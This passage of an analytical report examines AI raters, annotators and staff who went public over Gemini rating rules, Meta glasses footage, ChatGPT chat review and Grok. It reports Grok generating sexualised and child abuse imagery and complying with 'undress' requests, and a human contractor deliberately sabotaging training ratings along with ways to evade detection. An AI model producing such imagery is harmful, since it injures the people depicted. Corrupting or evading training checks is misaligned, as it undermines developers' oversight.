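Raters could catch medical mistakes when they knew enough. The evaluator who told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about the false claim that ginkgo could control a movement disorder worked for one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors. A rater who had never heard of the disorder might have given the same answer a good score for being clear and confident. The rule therefore plausibly let some mistakes through, but this example doesn't show how many, or whether other checks caught them before the public saw the answers.

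Google could investigate this with its own records. Doctors could recheck a random sample of medical answers that raters scored before and after the change, and count how often the raters missed a serious mistake. If raters missed many more after December 2024 but scored everyday subjects as accurately as before, the rule would be a likely cause. Google could then compare scores that had an expertise note with scores that didn't. To find out whether the public was affected, it would also need to check which of those scores it used to train a model or to choose a version for release. Google has not published such a study, and outsiders do not have the records to do one.

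## The annotators who described private recordings and chats to reporters, 2026

Unlike Google's raters, who worried about Gemini's answers, the annotators who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses worried about the people in it. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were viewing recordings of people using the toilet, undressing and having sex. They worked for Sama, a supplier whose past clients included OpenAI. Within seven weeks, Meta had ended a major contract with Sama, and Sama had announced 1,108 layoffs.

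In September, contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users also spoke to a reporter without permission.

### What the annotators saw

The Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera and an AI assistant that can translate a menu or describe what the wearer is looking at. Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, investigated them with the two newspapers. The reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, including several who annotated video, images or speech for Meta.

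One worker described seeing people on the toilet or getting undressed. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers say Meta Ray-Ban AI glasses expose intimate moments* (2026) quotes the worker as saying, "I don't think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording." Another said a wearer put the glasses on a bedside table, and his wife then came in and undressed. Workers also saw bank cards, and wearers watching pornography.

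The reporters did not see the footage or the rooms where people labelled it, and some of the people they interviewed had worked on other projects. But several annotators gave similar descriptions, and former Meta employees in the United States said they had watched live annotation for several of the company's projects. Meta confirmed part of the story. Vallance reports in *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos* that the company said subcontracted workers might sometimes review content from the glasses to improve people's "experience". The only evidence for the intimate scenes is still the workers' accounts.

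### How a recording reached Nairobi

UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains most clearly how the images reach contractors. When a wearer looks at a plant and asks what it is, for example, the glasses take a picture, and Meta's AI uses it to answer. Meta then sends a portion of these exchanges to contractors, who rate whether the answer was useful or accurate. According to The Decoder, workers at Sama also labelled and described the objects in images and videos to help Meta train its models to recognise them.

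The glasses can also take a picture by mistake. At first, a wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before asking about something in view. In late 2024, Meta changed the assistant to infer from the question whether it needed a picture. This made the glasses easier to use, but it also made an accidental photo more likely when they mistook another remark for "Hey Meta". A feature called Live AI, available in the United States and Canada, lets a wearer hold a continuous conversation with the assistant and can capture video clips.

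UploadVR stresses that ordinary photos and videos go to the wearer's phone, and that neither Meta nor its contractors view them. If so, some of the workers' descriptions are hard to explain. A single picture taken by accident could easily show somebody undressing, but a clip of a wearer putting the glasses down before his wife walks in sounds more like a Live AI session he forgot to end. Nobody has said publicly which feature captured which scene. If most of the intimate footage was accidental, Meta could reduce it by making the assistant harder to trigger. That would not help with footage wearers captured on purpose without realising a stranger might see it.

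### What the terms said and what the filter missed

Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Its privacy policy allowed it to keep voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent. But The Decoder found that, under the terms for the AI features, the assistant automatically processed speech, text, images and sometimes video, which Meta could share with third parties. Users could not turn the processing off.

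Meta's policies did mention that people might review content, according to TechCabal. It was less clear whether wearers could refuse. Fortune (2026) attributed the footage to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while UploadVR wrote that Meta AI offered no way to opt out of human review, though they may have meant different settings. European retailers gave the reporters inconsistent answers about whether recordings left the device. Others who might be recorded, such as a wearer's spouse or guest, had not agreed to any terms.

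Meta said it filtered the data to protect people's privacy before contractors saw it, including by blurring faces and number plates. The annotators said the filter sometimes failed. Even if it had always worked, it would have been a poor safeguard for this material, because annotators would still have seen naked people in bedrooms, with only their faces blurred.

The filter's weakness should not have surprised Meta. In August 2025, six months before the story about the glasses, Business Insider interviewed four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through two other suppliers, Alignerr and Outlier. The contractors had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Fortune's *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025) reports that they found unredacted personal data more common on Meta's projects than on similar work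 for other clients.

Two other safeguards did work as described, but they dealt with different risks. A light on the front of the glasses comes on whenever they capture an image, which helps only people who notice it and know what it means. Sama also stopped annotators from bringing recording devices into the workplace, which made the footage harder to leak, but annotators still had to watch it.

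### Whether the annotators complained first

It is not known whether any annotator raised the matter with Sama or Meta before speaking to the reporters. Neither company has identified a channel through which they could have done so.

Complaining was difficult for the annotators. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) reports that some felt unable to refuse assignments. Sama had them sign strict confidentiality agreements, which limited what they could say in public. Without the agreements' wording, it is impossible to tell whether an annotator could have described a clip to someone at Meta, whose data it was.

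The gap matters because different failures could have led to the same newspaper story. An annotator might have reported the bedroom footage and heard nothing back, in which case the companies ignored a warning. Others might have known of a way to report it but feared they would lose their jobs for using it. Or perhaps nobody had told them of one. Each failure would need a different fix, and a new reporting form would help only with the last.

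Sama's workers had some reason to expect trouble. Former Facebook moderators have been fighting Sama and Meta in the Kenyan courts since 2022 over pay, mental health and dismissals. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports claims that some lost their jobs after trying to organise a union and were then kept out of similar work with another contractor. These allegations concern a different job, and Sama has defended its treatment of staff, but Sama's annotators almost certainly knew about them.

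### The aftermath

Britain's data watchdog quickly called the report "concerning" and said it was writing to Meta. By 9 March, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation led by Mercy Mutemi, had petitioned Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner to investigate. HapaKenya's *Oversight Lab petitions ODPC to probe Ray-Ban Meta glasses for privacy violations* (2026) reports that Mutemi also warned Meta and Sama of legal action if they retaliated against the workers. On 31 March the commissioner's office confirmed that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. It does not appear to have announced a result.

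Meta paused its work with Sama and then ended it. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act and said it had tried but failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) reported that the layoffs were due to take effect at the end of April.

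Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta and moved into work such as AI data labelling, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), although some of the coverage described the 1,108 workers as content moderators. Sama said only that Meta had ended "a major engagement" in Nairobi, so it is unclear how many of the 1,108 had worked on the glasses. Most of them cannot have talked to the reporters, because only about 30 employees did.

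In March, users sued Meta in a federal court in California, accusing it of promising privacy while sending recordings to contractors. On 31 August the plaintiffs expanded the lawsuit to include people who had never worn the glasses but appeared in the recordings, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026) reported on 12 August that the digital rights group HateAid had filed a criminal complaint in Germany against Meta and companies that sell the glasses.

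The annotators got their strongest official support in September, when Hamburg's data regulator reported on the glasses. Rijo (2026) writes in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* that Meta could not rely on consent or "legitimate interest", two grounds companies commonly use to justify handling personal data under European law, to train AI on bystanders' data. A technical examination found no active facial recognition. The regulator assessed the glasses rather than the annotators' accounts, so its finding supports their concern about consent but doesn't confirm any particular scene they described.

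Thirty former moderators are also suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings in a new case in Kenya, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One accuses the companies of dismissing people who did not conform. There is no sign that any of the thirty worked on the glasses.

### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure to meet them. The Africa Tech Workers Movement, which has campaigned alongside The Oversight Lab, called the decision retaliation for speaking out.

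Meta and Sama could both be telling the truth, because a client can decide that a supplier isn't good enough without telling the supplier. Meta and the workers' group might even be describing the same decision. If the standard Sama failed to meet was keeping its workers quiet, Meta ended the contract because they had talked. Meta's explanation therefore means little until the company says which standard it meant.

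The timing makes some connection with the investigation likely. Sama issued the notices 48 days after the story appeared and 16 days after the Kenyan regulator confirmed its inquiry. By comparison, Google ended Appen's contract eight months after Ed Stackhouse's letter. But Meta may have wanted to stop strangers from seeing its customers undress, and pausing the work was a reasonable way to do that. It may also have wanted to leave a country where it faced an inquiry and several lawsuits, as HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) speculates. Under either explanation, the workers would have lost their jobs because of what they revealed, but not as punishment for revealing it.

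Meta's records could probably show why it dropped Sama. Audits or complaints about Sama from before 27 February would strongly support Meta's account and undermine Sama's. A message proposing to drop Sama because its staff had spoken to journalists would support the workers' group's account.

It would also help to know where the work went. If Meta stopped sending such footage to people, or greatly improved the filter first, it was probably responding to the privacy problem. If it sent the same footage through the same filter to a supplier whose workers were less likely to talk to reporters, privacy can't have been the reason. The Standard mentions reports that Majorel, another outsourcing firm, would replace Sama. But Majorel had been involved in an earlier transfer of Facebook moderation from Sama, so those reports may have confused the two contracts.

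Contractors for Alignerr and Outlier, two other Meta suppliers, had also told reporters about private data in 2025. If Meta kept working with those firms on the same terms, retaliation against Sama's workers would look less likely, although the earlier disclosures caused less of a scandal.

Some of this evidence may come out in court. The California case concerns what Meta did with recordings, so the plaintiffs have reason to ask for records of its dealings with contractors. Sama's workers could also try to sue Meta in Kenya, where the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that moderators could bring claims against the company.

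### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

On 14 September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT conversations. The report drew on leaked internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who worked on them. When asked, this person said users did not know that people were reading their chats.

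The raters see a conversation, summarise what the user wanted and score several possible replies from one to seven. They also see a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's earlier chats that can include their location, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. They do not see usernames. In some conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret.

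OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a Privacy Filter, which removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. It admitted that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, or "content with personal significance in context", especially in short conversations. For example, a colleague could easily recognise an unnamed user who mentions a rare illness and the small school where they teach.

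OpenAI at first did not directly answer when 404 Media asked whether it had ever told users that contractors might read their chats. After the story appeared, the company pointed to a help page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". The Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* found that the notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but not where most users would see it. The setting that allows OpenAI to use chats for training is on by default for individual customers and off by default for business and education accounts.

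A week later, Cox interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which had more than 10,000 people. Two worked for Mercor, which supplies AI trainers, and 404 Media kept all three anonymous because they weren't permitted to speak to the press. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that contractors were losing their jobs for having AI do the rating for them. Mercor replied that its contracts "strictly prohibit" the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in that report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

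None of these accounts shows whether the contractors had tried to raise a concern with Mercor or OpenAI. They asked one another for advice in Slack channels, often about whether a colleague's work was AI-generated. One person on Project Lily complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, a problem OpenAI would presumably want to hear about.

### The contractor who chose the worst answers

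A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies that the article does not name, told Cox they felt guilty about the work. They said they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

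They were probably right about their own effect. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the better answer will still get 77 per cent of the votes. If that rater is as skilled as the others but tries to pick the worse answer, it will get 74 per cent. Each saboteur cancels out an honest colleague's vote, while a random chooser only wastes their own. The better answer would still win in both cases if enough people rated each task, but when only one person rates a task, there are no other votes to correct a bad rating.

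A developer could look for saboteurs by checking how often each rater agrees with the majority. This should quickly expose someone who always picks the worse answer, but someone who switches between random and bad choices is harder to distinguish from a tired rater. The developer could also remove the wrong people, because a doctor who marks down a convincing but false medical answer will disagree with the majority too.

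The developer learns nothing about the objection. It sees slightly noisier data and may respond by tightening its checks on all its raters. It would have learned more from even a rude comment on a task. The contractor avoided the risk of complaining, but users who had done nothing wrong might get worse answers.

This is one anonymous person's story, and Cox could not have verified it from the ratings alone. It is also uncertain how common such sabotage is. The checks in the documents he saw targeted contractors who used AI. Reviewers watched for people who finished very quickly, which might catch someone clicking at random, but a patient saboteur could wait before choosing.

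### Whether privacy is a safety concern

The annotators in Nairobi had noticed that a product was harming its users and people nearby, though they did not claim that Meta's AI was giving dangerous answers or escaping anyone's control. The harm came partly from how the product worked, because it could switch on by mistake and its filter let intimate images through. Only Meta could correct those faults, and the annotators saw the results before the public did. In these respects they were like a rater who spots a wrong drug dose.

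Users also care about this harm. Tran, Lu and colleagues, of the University of Washington and Rutgers University, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed their health with a chatbot. People may share such details only because they believe no human is reading.

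The argument against calling this a safety matter is that the model did nothing wrong. Amazon, Apple and Google have also used contractors to review what people say to their assistants, and a company could mishandle bedroom footage without using AI. Privacy law already covers the problem and has its own regulators. OpenAI's arrangements reflect a similar distinction, since Project Lily is separate from the manual checks for users who might hurt someone.

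OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026) classifies the glasses case as an AI incident, but it is weak support. The entry comes from an automated monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which warns that such entries do not represent its official views. The entry's AI-generated summary also claims that over 1,100 workers reported seeing graphic or private content, but that is roughly how many people Sama laid off, not how many spoke to the reporters.

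The objection is more convincing for Project Lily than for the glasses. A contractor who reads a ChatGPT conversation sees something the user chose to type, and there is no sign that ChatGPT recorded it by accident. The ratings also have a safety purpose. Contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop talking as if it were a person, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame an earlier model's flattery for users' suicides. If OpenAI stopped people from reading real conversations, it would protect users' privacy but could find it harder to correct that behaviour. It could reduce the conflict by clearly asking users for permission first, as Apple did for Siri after a similar scandal in 2019.

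## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six cases. It separates the annotators who labelled footage from Meta's glasses from the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, because the two groups worked for different developers and got different answers. "Unknown" means nobody has said publicly.

| Case | Position | Concern | Tried first | Where it went public | Developer's answer | What they lost | Borne out? |
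|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | Unpaid red-teamer and customer | Weak safeguards, no visible plan for stronger models | Red-team staff, then an OpenAI director | His own essay and podcast, a year later | Staff: outside the programme's scope. Director: would handle it internally | Place on the red team | Partly: safeguards failed his tests, but later ones were better |
| Bard, 2023 | Rater at Appen | Too little time to check answers | Unknown | Letter to two senators | Ratings don't directly affect output; the dispute is Appen's | Job, for about three weeks | Deadlines: yes. Harm to users: unknown |
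| Sora, 2024 | Unpaid artists with early access | Unpaid work, publicity, approval of videos | One artist criticised the project to OpenAI; formal complaints unknown | Open access page and letter | Taking part was voluntary | Early access, for every artist | Lack of pay: yes. Approval rule: disputed |
| Gemini, 2024 | Raters at GlobalLogic | Scoring answers outside their expertise | Objection in an internal chat | TechCrunch; source unknown | Raters also judge style and format | Nothing known | Rule: yes. Effect on answers: unknown |
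| Meta glasses, 2026 | Annotators at Sama | Intimate footage of people unaware of reviewers | Unknown | Two Swedish newspapers | Contractors sometimes review filtered content | Jobs, in 1,108 layoffs; how many worked on the glasses is unknown | Human review: yes. Intimate scenes: workers' accounts only |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Contracted raters | Users unaware that people read their chats | Unknown | 404 Media | A filter removes details; a help page discloses the practice | Nothing known | Human reading: yes. Users' ignorance: likely, despite the help page |

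The developers seldom denied what the outsiders described. Google did not dispute the wording of its rule on skipping, Meta confirmed that contractors review some recordings, and OpenAI confirmed that people read some chats. Google did, however, deny that an AI flagged slow raters at Appen. The companies mostly argued about what the facts meant, replying, for example, that ratings do not directly affect a model.

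The outsiders were therefore right about what they saw more often than their fears were shown to be justified. A rater could see a three-minute deadline, but only someone with the developer's records could find out whether it let a wrong drug dose through. Labenz could check his fears more easily than the raters could, because he could run his old prompts on each new release, and the results partly reassured him.

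### How well one pattern fits

The cases seem to follow a pattern in which a contact person cannot answer an outsider's question, the concern is wider than the assigned task, and the outsider goes public. Labenz's case fits this pattern closely, except that he went to a director first and kept the full story private for a year.

The other cases fit less well. Stackhouse had no contact at Google, only a comments box on each task. The Gemini contractor objected inside GlobalLogic, which had not written the rule and probably could not change it. Elwes criticised the Sora project to OpenAI, but the reply is unknown. Nobody has said whether the Nairobi annotators or the ChatGPT contractors asked any questions.

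People may have complained even where the reports don't mention it. The Gemini, Meta and ChatGPT cases depend largely on anonymous sources. If a reporter wrote that an annotator had complained to a particular manager in a particular week, the employer could easily identify the annotator.

The second part of the pattern holds in five cases. Stackhouse's job was to score answers one at a time, but he objected to the deadlines on all of them. The Nairobi annotators had to label what was in a picture, but they thought nobody should have sent it to them. Sora is the exception, because the artists had few assigned tasks and complained about the programme's terms.

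These cases were chosen because outsiders took them beyond the usual route, so the third part is weaker evidence than it looks. The Gemini case may not fit even that criterion, since the person who showed TechCrunch the guidelines could have been a rater, a manager at GlobalLogic or someone at Google.

### Safety concerns or labour grievances?

Whether a complaint is treated as a labour issue or a safety issue affects which company has to respond. In 2023 Google told Alba that it was "simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that suppliers determined their hours and "tasks assigned". Appen was responsible for responding to Stackhouse's letter if it was about working conditions, but Google was responsible if it was about Bard's accuracy, because Appen could not change Bard. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer that a complaint be treated as a labour issue.

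The argument for treating working conditions as a safety concern is that bad conditions make the checking fail. Hurried raters miss false answers, and raters who fear losing work may guess. One of Alba's contractors said that the "culture of fear" was "not conducive to getting the quality and the teamwork that you want". On this view, a rater's deadline is a safety matter, like the time an airline gives a mechanic to inspect an engine. The raters who spoke to the Guardian in 2025 made the same connection. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes the newspaper's description of what they felt they were putting out, "a product that's not safe for users".

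This argument is stronger for time than for pay. Raising Stackhouse's wage from $14.50 to $15 an hour would not have given him another seven minutes to check a list of side effects. Low pay could still reduce quality, but more slowly, for instance if experienced raters leave or turn down reviewer jobs.

The opposing argument is that safety language makes a pay dispute more newsworthy, because newspapers are more likely to cover a part-time worker who warns the Senate about a dangerous chatbot than one who wants 50 cents more an hour. Appen's raters had campaigned over pay and conditions for most of a year before the letter. Stackhouse said the fight had since become about "something bigger", the effect of AI on society, according to *Raters helped train Googles AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater*, Stackhouse (2023) told lawmakers to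 trust Google's workers, not Google, on regulating AI, and also gave his hourly wage.

The order of events has an innocent explanation, however. Appen's raters got their first AI tasks in January or February 2023, so they could not have warned anyone about Bard during the first months of their campaign. Stackhouse and Curtis also hoped that the labour charge might get Google to meet them and hear their concerns about AI, and they would have had little reason to hope for that if the concerns were only for show. A union can also have a selfish reason to say something true, and Google's own instructions confirmed that some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

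Raters also have an incentive to mention working conditions, such as deadlines, even if they care only about wrong medical answers. Newspapers may prefer a safety story, but American law gives workers clearer protection when they complain together about their conditions. The NLRB docket for the Appen case lists two allegations, discharge and coercive statements, and neither concerns the quality of a chatbot.

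Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told Alba that the raters' treatment was "a labor exploitation story". But she also asked why a machine that gives the weather forecast should advise people on medication doses, and said the workers trying to make it less terrible had "an impossible job". If she is right, the main problem is that Google offers answers on almost everything. Longer deadlines would improve the ratings but wouldn't solve that problem, so the raters would be putting too much of the blame on the checking rather than the product.

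One way to sort the cases is to ask how much of the concern would remain if the company met every demand about pay and conditions. All of Labenz's concern would remain, because it was about safety and he did not mind working unpaid.

Most of the concern in the two privacy cases would also remain if the annotators had good pay and generous deadlines, because an annotator would still be watching a stranger undress. But the annotators' distress at the footage and their feeling that they could not refuse it are labour matters, which Sama could have dealt with without Meta changing anything.

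The Sora case had the least to do with safety. Paying the artists and letting them publish freely would have settled nearly everything in their letter without changing the model. The approval rule has some bearing on safety, because it could have kept evidence of bias from the public, but the artists made little of this. They got news coverage by opening the model to strangers rather than by framing their pay dispute as a safety issue, which suggests that safety language isn't the obvious way to publicize such a dispute.

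Stackhouse's concern about Bard and his complaint about working conditions were both about short deadlines. Longer deadlines would have made his job better and his ratings more reliable, so it isn't useful to ask which problem really worried him. The argument about newsworthiness may explain why he wrote to senators who were about to lead a hearing on AI, but it gives no reason to doubt what he wrote.

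In the Gemini case, concerns about quality are easier to separate from demands for pay. The contractor who objected to the rule on skipping did so on grounds of accuracy and asked for no money. Higher pay would not have given the same raters the knowledge of cardiology they lacked, though it might have attracted people who had it. The union's letter of April 2025 was a pay demand with an argument about quality added. It is more reasonable to suspect these raters of borrowing the language of quality, because they didn't ask to change the rule on skipping, which threatened the quality of their work most directly.

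### Retaliation or a coincidence of timing?

When someone speaks up and then loses something, the company may be punishing them, carrying out a change it had already planned, or responding to the problem they revealed. The company's stated reason is a place to start, but companies can choose carefully which reasons they give.

OpenAI twice gave the disclosure itself as the reason. Labenz recalls OpenAI telling him that he was leaving the red team because he had been "talking to people outside of OpenAI", and the company suspended the Sora artists' access while it looked into the leak. The other companies gave different reasons. Appen cited "business conditions", Meta said Sama had not met its standards, and Sama gave its staff redundancy notices. Nobody has reported a penalty for the Gemini contractor who objected or for the people who described their work on ChatGPT. Other ChatGPT contractors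 lost their jobs, but for using AI.

The companies cited the disclosure as their reason only when people lost access, and gave other reasons when people lost wages. Four cases are too few to rule out chance, but the law may plausibly explain this. An American employer that admits it dismissed people for complaining together about their deadlines has almost conceded the case against it, while a developer that shuts off a volunteer's account risks much less by admitting why. OpenAI's openness about its reasons is therefore poor evidence that it behaved worse than Appen.

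Looking at who else suffered the loss helps more. Appen dismissed six organisers while it was offering bonuses for longer hours, so it probably chose them for what they had done. According to Alba, the six blamed both the organising and Stackhouse's letter.

By contrast, more than nine in ten of the people who lost their jobs at Sama had not spoken to the reporters, and most of the artists who lost access to Sora had no part in the protest. A loss this broad is weaker evidence that a company meant to punish the people who spoke, but it does not rule that out, because a developer could drop a whole supplier to get rid of outspoken workers without finding out who they are. Shannon Wait, the union organiser, told Fraizer that Google's use of contractors "is a union-busting tool in and of itself". Even if the GlobalLogic raters won a union contract, Google could stop using the company.

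The effect on other workers may be much the same whatever the motive. An annotator at another supplier who hears about Sama will learn that hundreds of colleagues can lose their jobs because someone went to a newspaper. Colleagues who know this may also try to stop anyone from speaking.

Alba reports a smaller example of the same problem. Accenture, another Google supplier, briefly moved some of the people writing answers for Bard onto obscene and graphic prompts. After one worker complained to Accenture's human resources department, the American team's project abruptly ended, while some of their counterparts in Manila continued to work on Bard. Someone may have taken the complaint seriously and stopped the distressing work, or the company may have found it easier to use people who had not complained. The order of events fits both explanations, and it would also fit if the project had already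 been about to end.

Of the six cases, Appen's is the most likely to have involved retaliation. Retaliation is possible in Labenz's case, though OpenAI also had a secret to protect, and the question is unresolved for Meta and Sama. OpenAI's suspension of the Sora artists looks more like a security measure, since somebody was giving out access to an unreleased model.

### xAI's own staff

Employees of the developer should find it easier to raise concerns than outside testers and raters. They have a manager at the company, can ask colleagues on other teams, and do not depend on a supplier to pass on a message. The experience of staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests that these advantages are real but limited.

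Business Insider (2025) reported in September that workers at xAI had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* reports that twelve current and former workers said they regularly encountered sexually explicit material at work. One had quit because of it. Some users had asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, for such material, and Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* reports that staff said Grok had sometimes produced it.

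xAI has hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs to improve them, much as Google's raters score Gemini's. The company at first told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. By the summer of 2025 it had changed the rule, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Google had made a similar change seven or eight months earlier, when it stopped raters from skipping subjects they did not understand. In both companies, skipping had been a way to keep unsuitable ratings out of the data.

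It is unclear whether the twelve workers complained to a manager before they spoke to Business Insider. Safety teams at X, Musk's social network, did repeatedly warn management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that these teams also had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. These details come from former employees and other insiders, some of them anonymous, and neither xAI nor X answered the reporters' detailed questions.

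In December, xAI built its editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a picture. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok then made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) confirmed that analysts had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that seemed to come from Grok.

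The September story did not exactly predict the January scandal, much of which was about altered photographs of real people. The story was about what users asked of Grok and what Grok sometimes made for them. One worker described something closer to the scandal, estimating that Grok had complied with about 90 per cent of the requests to "undress" someone that the worker saw from the spring of 2025. But that estimate became public only after the scandal, when it was easier to see which requests had mattered. Tangermann notes that xAI sent no reports for 2024 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. That is weak evidence about the later failure, because xAI did not launch Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, until 2025.

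X's in-house safety teams at least reached management, which Stackhouse, an outsider, could not do at Google. Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, may have got further. In a 2026 lawsuit, he alleges that he repeatedly warned executives about Grok's safety and that Musk once had to intervene when a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, preferred releasing an unsafe model to a poor one. Kim also alleges that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, before he could present his safety findings to the team, and said only that they should go their separate ways. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported that neither xAI nor its current owner, SpaceX, had formally commented.

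If Kim's account is right, his position got his concerns heard but did not protect his job. It did give him a claim under California's whistleblower law, whereas Labenz, an unpaid volunteer, had no job to sue over. There is no report that xAI punished workers for speaking to Business Insider. The company had laid off 500 people, including senior data annotation staff, earlier that month, before the story was published. The story therefore cannot have caused those layoffs, though losing a job may have made some people more willing to talk.

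The workers' warning had been public for more than three months when the wave of images began. There is no sign that it delayed the new tools in December. In January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", even though his staff's accounts had been in the press since September.

Officials acted once the images had spread. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes demands and condemnations from Britain, the European Union, India and several other governments by 6 January. X later announced restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing, and xAI advertised new safety jobs. In September, by contrast, the people who could have changed Grok were free to ignore the warning. The British regulator's quick letter to Meta over the glasses shows that a newspaper story can be enough to prompt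 an official response, but workers who speak to a newspaper cannot count on getting one.

An ignored warning may later serve as evidence of what a company knew. On 23 November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X. Oregon accuses them of failing to disclose known risks, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The company replied that it had acted promptly when people found ways to misuse Grok Imagine "earlier this year". The workers' accounts from September 2025 could help show that it had reason to act sooner, although not all of them concerned Grok Imagine. It is unclear whether either state will use them.

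## Which reporting channels would have worked in these cases

By the end of 2026, outsiders had more places to take a concern than Labenz had in 2022. The table compares the main ones against the five tests. It shows what each channel is supposed to offer, because there is little public evidence of what happens to outsiders who use them.

| Channel | Permitted | Reaches someone with authority over the model | Independent of the person's manager | Returns an answer | Protects work or access |
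|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Yes, for anyone providing services | Yes, up to a board committee | Mostly | Yes, but with no deadline for safety concerns | OpenAI promises not to retaliate; suppliers may not be bound |
| Google's code of conduct and internal policies | Yes, for its extended workforce | Probably | Yes | Within 90 days, according to Google DeepMind | Promised; effect on suppliers unclear |
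| A supplier's hotline | Usually | No | Seldom | Varies | Varies |
| Bug bounties and flaw reports | Yes, within their rules | Yes, for faults engineers can fix | Mostly | Usually | Sometimes protects an account, not a job |
| EU whistleblower tool | Yes, for people professionally connected to a developer | Only through a regulator | Yes | Yes, through a secure inbox | Anonymity, and legal protection within the EU |

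### OpenAI's policy

In January, OpenAI (2026) issued a version of its Raising Concerns Policy that covers employees, interns, "members of OpenAI's extended workforce, and anyone else providing services to OpenAI". That includes contracted raters and paid red-teamers. An unpaid tester arguably provides a service too, but the policy does not mention testers, and in the accompanying announcement OpenAI (2026) described the policy as protecting employees.

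People can report insufficient safeguards, privacy risks or "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" to OpenAI's Compliance team or through its Integrity Line. This hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them. Compliance can pass a safety concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

Labenz is the person OpenAI's Integrity Line would have helped most. His two concerns, the weak safeguards and the lack of a visible plan, are the kind the company now invites. But it introduced the line in April 2024, about a year and a half after it removed him from the red team.

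Even today, Labenz might not get the answer he wanted. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadlines for safety concerns. Compliance only tells the person when its review is over. The review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Labenz could learn that the right people had considered his concern, but not what they had decided. Compliance also consults "relevant subject matter experts", who might be the staff he was complaining about.

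The Integrity Line was already running when the artists opened Sora to the public in November 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the policy then in force that "all employees should feel free to raise issues of concern", so it is unclear whether the artists, as outside testers, could have used the line. It would have done little about their complaints over pay and publicity, though the approval rule might have qualified as a safety concern.

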